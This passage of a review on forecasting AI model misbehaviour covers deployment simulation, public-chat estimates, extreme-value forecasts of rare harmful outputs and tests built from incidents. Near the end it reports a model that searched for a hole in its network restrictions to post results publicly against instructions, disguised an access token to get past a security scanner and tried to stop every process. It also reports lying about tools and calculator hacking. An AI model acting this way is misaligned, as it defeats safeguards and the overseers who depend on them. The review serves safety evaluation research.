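| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
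| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would roughly triple. It also forecast a fall in fabricated facts, which instead became more common.

### Forecasting the direction of change

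OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, include results on "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These results cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and results on the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all the tracked behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

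The two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremism, where no model failed on any of the challenging prompts, so those prompts could not show a change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right in nine and the challenging prompts in seven. A larger or harder set of extremism prompts might therefore have closed much of the gap.

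In the other 14 cases, where rates changed less, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times. Neither is much better than guessing, though errors about small changes matter less.

### Comparison with assuming no change

A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

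The average depends heavily on the most common behaviours. Leaving out fabricated facts would put the simulation ahead, while leaving out lying about tools would make it look much worse. Because of a copying error, an earlier version of the analysis put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error favoured the simulation, but even with it the difference was not statistically significant.

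For six of nine behaviours, the simulation's rate estimates were also more accurate than those based on challenging prompts (p = 0.047). The researchers corrected an error in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

For behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of 11 cases. This comparison favours the simulation because assuming no change is, by definition, wrong by at least that factor in all 11 cases. Developers also can't tell in advance which behaviours will change this much. For behaviours that changed less, the simulation was more accurate in only three of nine cases. The simulation is useful as a warning of large changes, but it adds some error when rates change little.

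Across 60 forecasts for three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are consistently a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that assume no change. Both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

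The direction of the errors is more concerning. Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of more than 1.5, and all nine were too low. A developer who relied on them would have been too optimistic about each of those behaviours.

### The error in calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate rose to 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three. Chance can't explain the difference, because in a simulation of 200,000 replies the forecast corresponds to three or four cases and the actual rate to about 70.

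To find the causes of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies to its own users' conversations. This splits the error into two factors:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / second simulation) × (second simulation / forecast)

The first factor measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real product, because the model and the kinds of conversation are the same in both. The second measures the effect of the change in conversations, because the two simulations it compares differ only in whose conversations they use.

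If the simulated environment had matched deployment perfectly, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Flaws in the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between the software that ran the model in the simulation and the software that runs it for users. The two sources of error can also cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

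OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this good news because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. Before a release, they can also check the simulated environment by simulating the current model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its known rates in deployment. This check could still miss a problem that affects only the new model, for example if the new model uses a tool that the current one rarely used.

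The change in conversations had a small effect, but the releases were only a few months apart. A new product feature or a much more capable model could change what people ask far more. Even during a single deployment, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, which they had not done for these forecasts.

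### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

A forecast can cover only behaviours that someone has thought to track. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before the model's release. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about when they ran the search.

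Researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in GPT-5.4 more than about three times per 100,000 replies, and a search of real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations. The conclusion that the prediction was correct depends on the assumption that the search finds any new kind of misalignment that appears at least ten times.

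In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI has since published estimates of disallowed content based on representative conversations, as it had for GPT-5.4. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods.

### Simulating the tools that agents use

Simulation is harder for agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. The result of each use can depend on files, websites and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk the harm the test is meant to predict, such as a leak of private data.

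Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents running GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5, then unreleased, redo the last part of each one. The simulator had access to what had happened in the original task and could run commands in a copy of the code from that time. It could also look up past tool results and had read-only access to some network services.

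To measure realism, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 which of two endings was real and which was simulated. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, and a stronger judge might still find differences.

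Realistic endings don't guarantee accurate rates, so the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks. The simulated rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the margin of error. Because the model and tasks were the same, this test was easier than forecasting a new model's behaviour. The original record will also be less useful for simulating a new model that approaches a task differently.

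### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they could use WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

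*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. The rates estimated from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11. WildChat also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to the real one, although the original conversations predate that model by more than a year.

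Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a reply that sounds confident gives little sign of what the model was unsure about.

Estimates from WildChat were much less accurate for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools. They state that errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. That is hard to reconcile with an average factor of 3.6 for all misaligned behaviours, which include these six, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Lower accuracy for these behaviours is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages.

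With public data, outsiders can compare models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this for 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.973). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure general quality, in which case ordinary conversations would still reveal little about rare, serious failures. GPT-5.4 may also favour models from OpenAI, the company that made it. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share this bias.

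WildChat therefore lets outsiders find common failures in conversation and roughly estimate their frequency. They still need a developer to publish real rates to learn how far off their estimates are. Outside researchers can also work within the company. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research organization Transluce, describes a six-week project, agreed in November 2026, in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well its alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

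### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI estimates that its simulations can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million replies, a simulation of a million replies has a 90% chance of missing it, but a service that sends a billion replies a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict rare failures from tests in which none occur. A language model's output is partly random, so a model can refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it once. The paper calls the chance that a request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. This probability is more informative than a single pass or fail, and its highest values in a small test indicate how high it might go in a larger set of requests.

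The forecast takes four steps:

- Estimate the elicitation probability p of each request in the test.
- Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
- Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to ln n, where one request in n scores at least that high.
- Extend the line to the number of requests expected in deployment.

For example, suppose a test of 1,000 requests shows that the top 1% have an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend follows a straight line, it will fall by another third with each tenfold increase in requests.

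| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of requests above a given score shrinks exponentially as the score rises. If the true pattern is different, or the test is too small to include scores high enough for the pattern to hold, the forecast will be wrong.

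The highest probability is only part of the risk, because many small probabilities can add up. If 500,000 requests each have a one in 500,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

### How well did the extreme-value forecasts do?

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

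The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but a developer could not tell which ones would fail. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

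To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would output one fixed sentence of instructions, such as a particular way of making chlorine gas, although a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller check using sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of about 1.5, and the researchers correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any request would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average.

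All these forecasts assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, so they don't cover attackers who learn from each failure and change their approach. Jones and colleagues tested the method only on sets up to 1,000 times as large as the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would require extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, which nobody has checked.

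### Measuring small probabilities

Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 by repeating a request takes tens of thousands of answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) needed 10 to 20 times fewer. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each answer by how probable it was under the original model relative to the unsafe one. For example, if 200 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was on average 0.0005 times as probable under the original, the estimate for the original model is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or one in 10,000.

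They also showed that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour and differences between models. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B always chose the most probable next word, each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With random sampling and 10,000 tries per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

Small changes in wording had large effects. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings raised that chance to 19%. This is a problem for any extreme-value forecast, because users may phrase a request in ways the test did not include.

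Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts of the highest risk among unseen requests, but their test was easy. They pooled the rewordings of 309 requests and randomly put 30% in the test set and 70% in the deployment set. Nearly every original request therefore had versions in both, and the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

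### Tests built from real incidents

Safety tests can overstate or understate how safely agents behave in deployment. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real situations. All six models studied did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for models that most often misjudged what a test was measuring. Telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its score substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong.

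In other cases, tests before release missed serious problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a task for very long periods. After the company gave some staff access, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing evaluations had not revealed.

In one case, users had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions on its internet access, found one and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions blocked them. A test of only a few minutes would probably have missed this behaviour, because it would have ended before the model found the weakness.

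In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces that were rejoined when the program ran, and wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Each step could look acceptable to a safeguard that checked actions one at a time.

OpenAI suspended access and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. According to the company, improvements on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. This is some evidence that a model that improves on these tests also improves in deployment. However, the company gives no figures and made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the evaluations contributed.

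Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and the company judged the missed ones to be low in severity. The severity of one missed action depended partly on luck, because it was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, and it timed out before it ran.

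A replay may not reproduce the original failure, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. If an unfixed failure recurs in only 30% of replays, there is a 34% chance that it will not appear in any of three replays. Evaluators therefore need to replay each incident many times, both with and without the safeguards. Even then, the results apply only to failures like those already seen, and OpenAI's earlier tests had not included the kind of failure in the GitHub incident.
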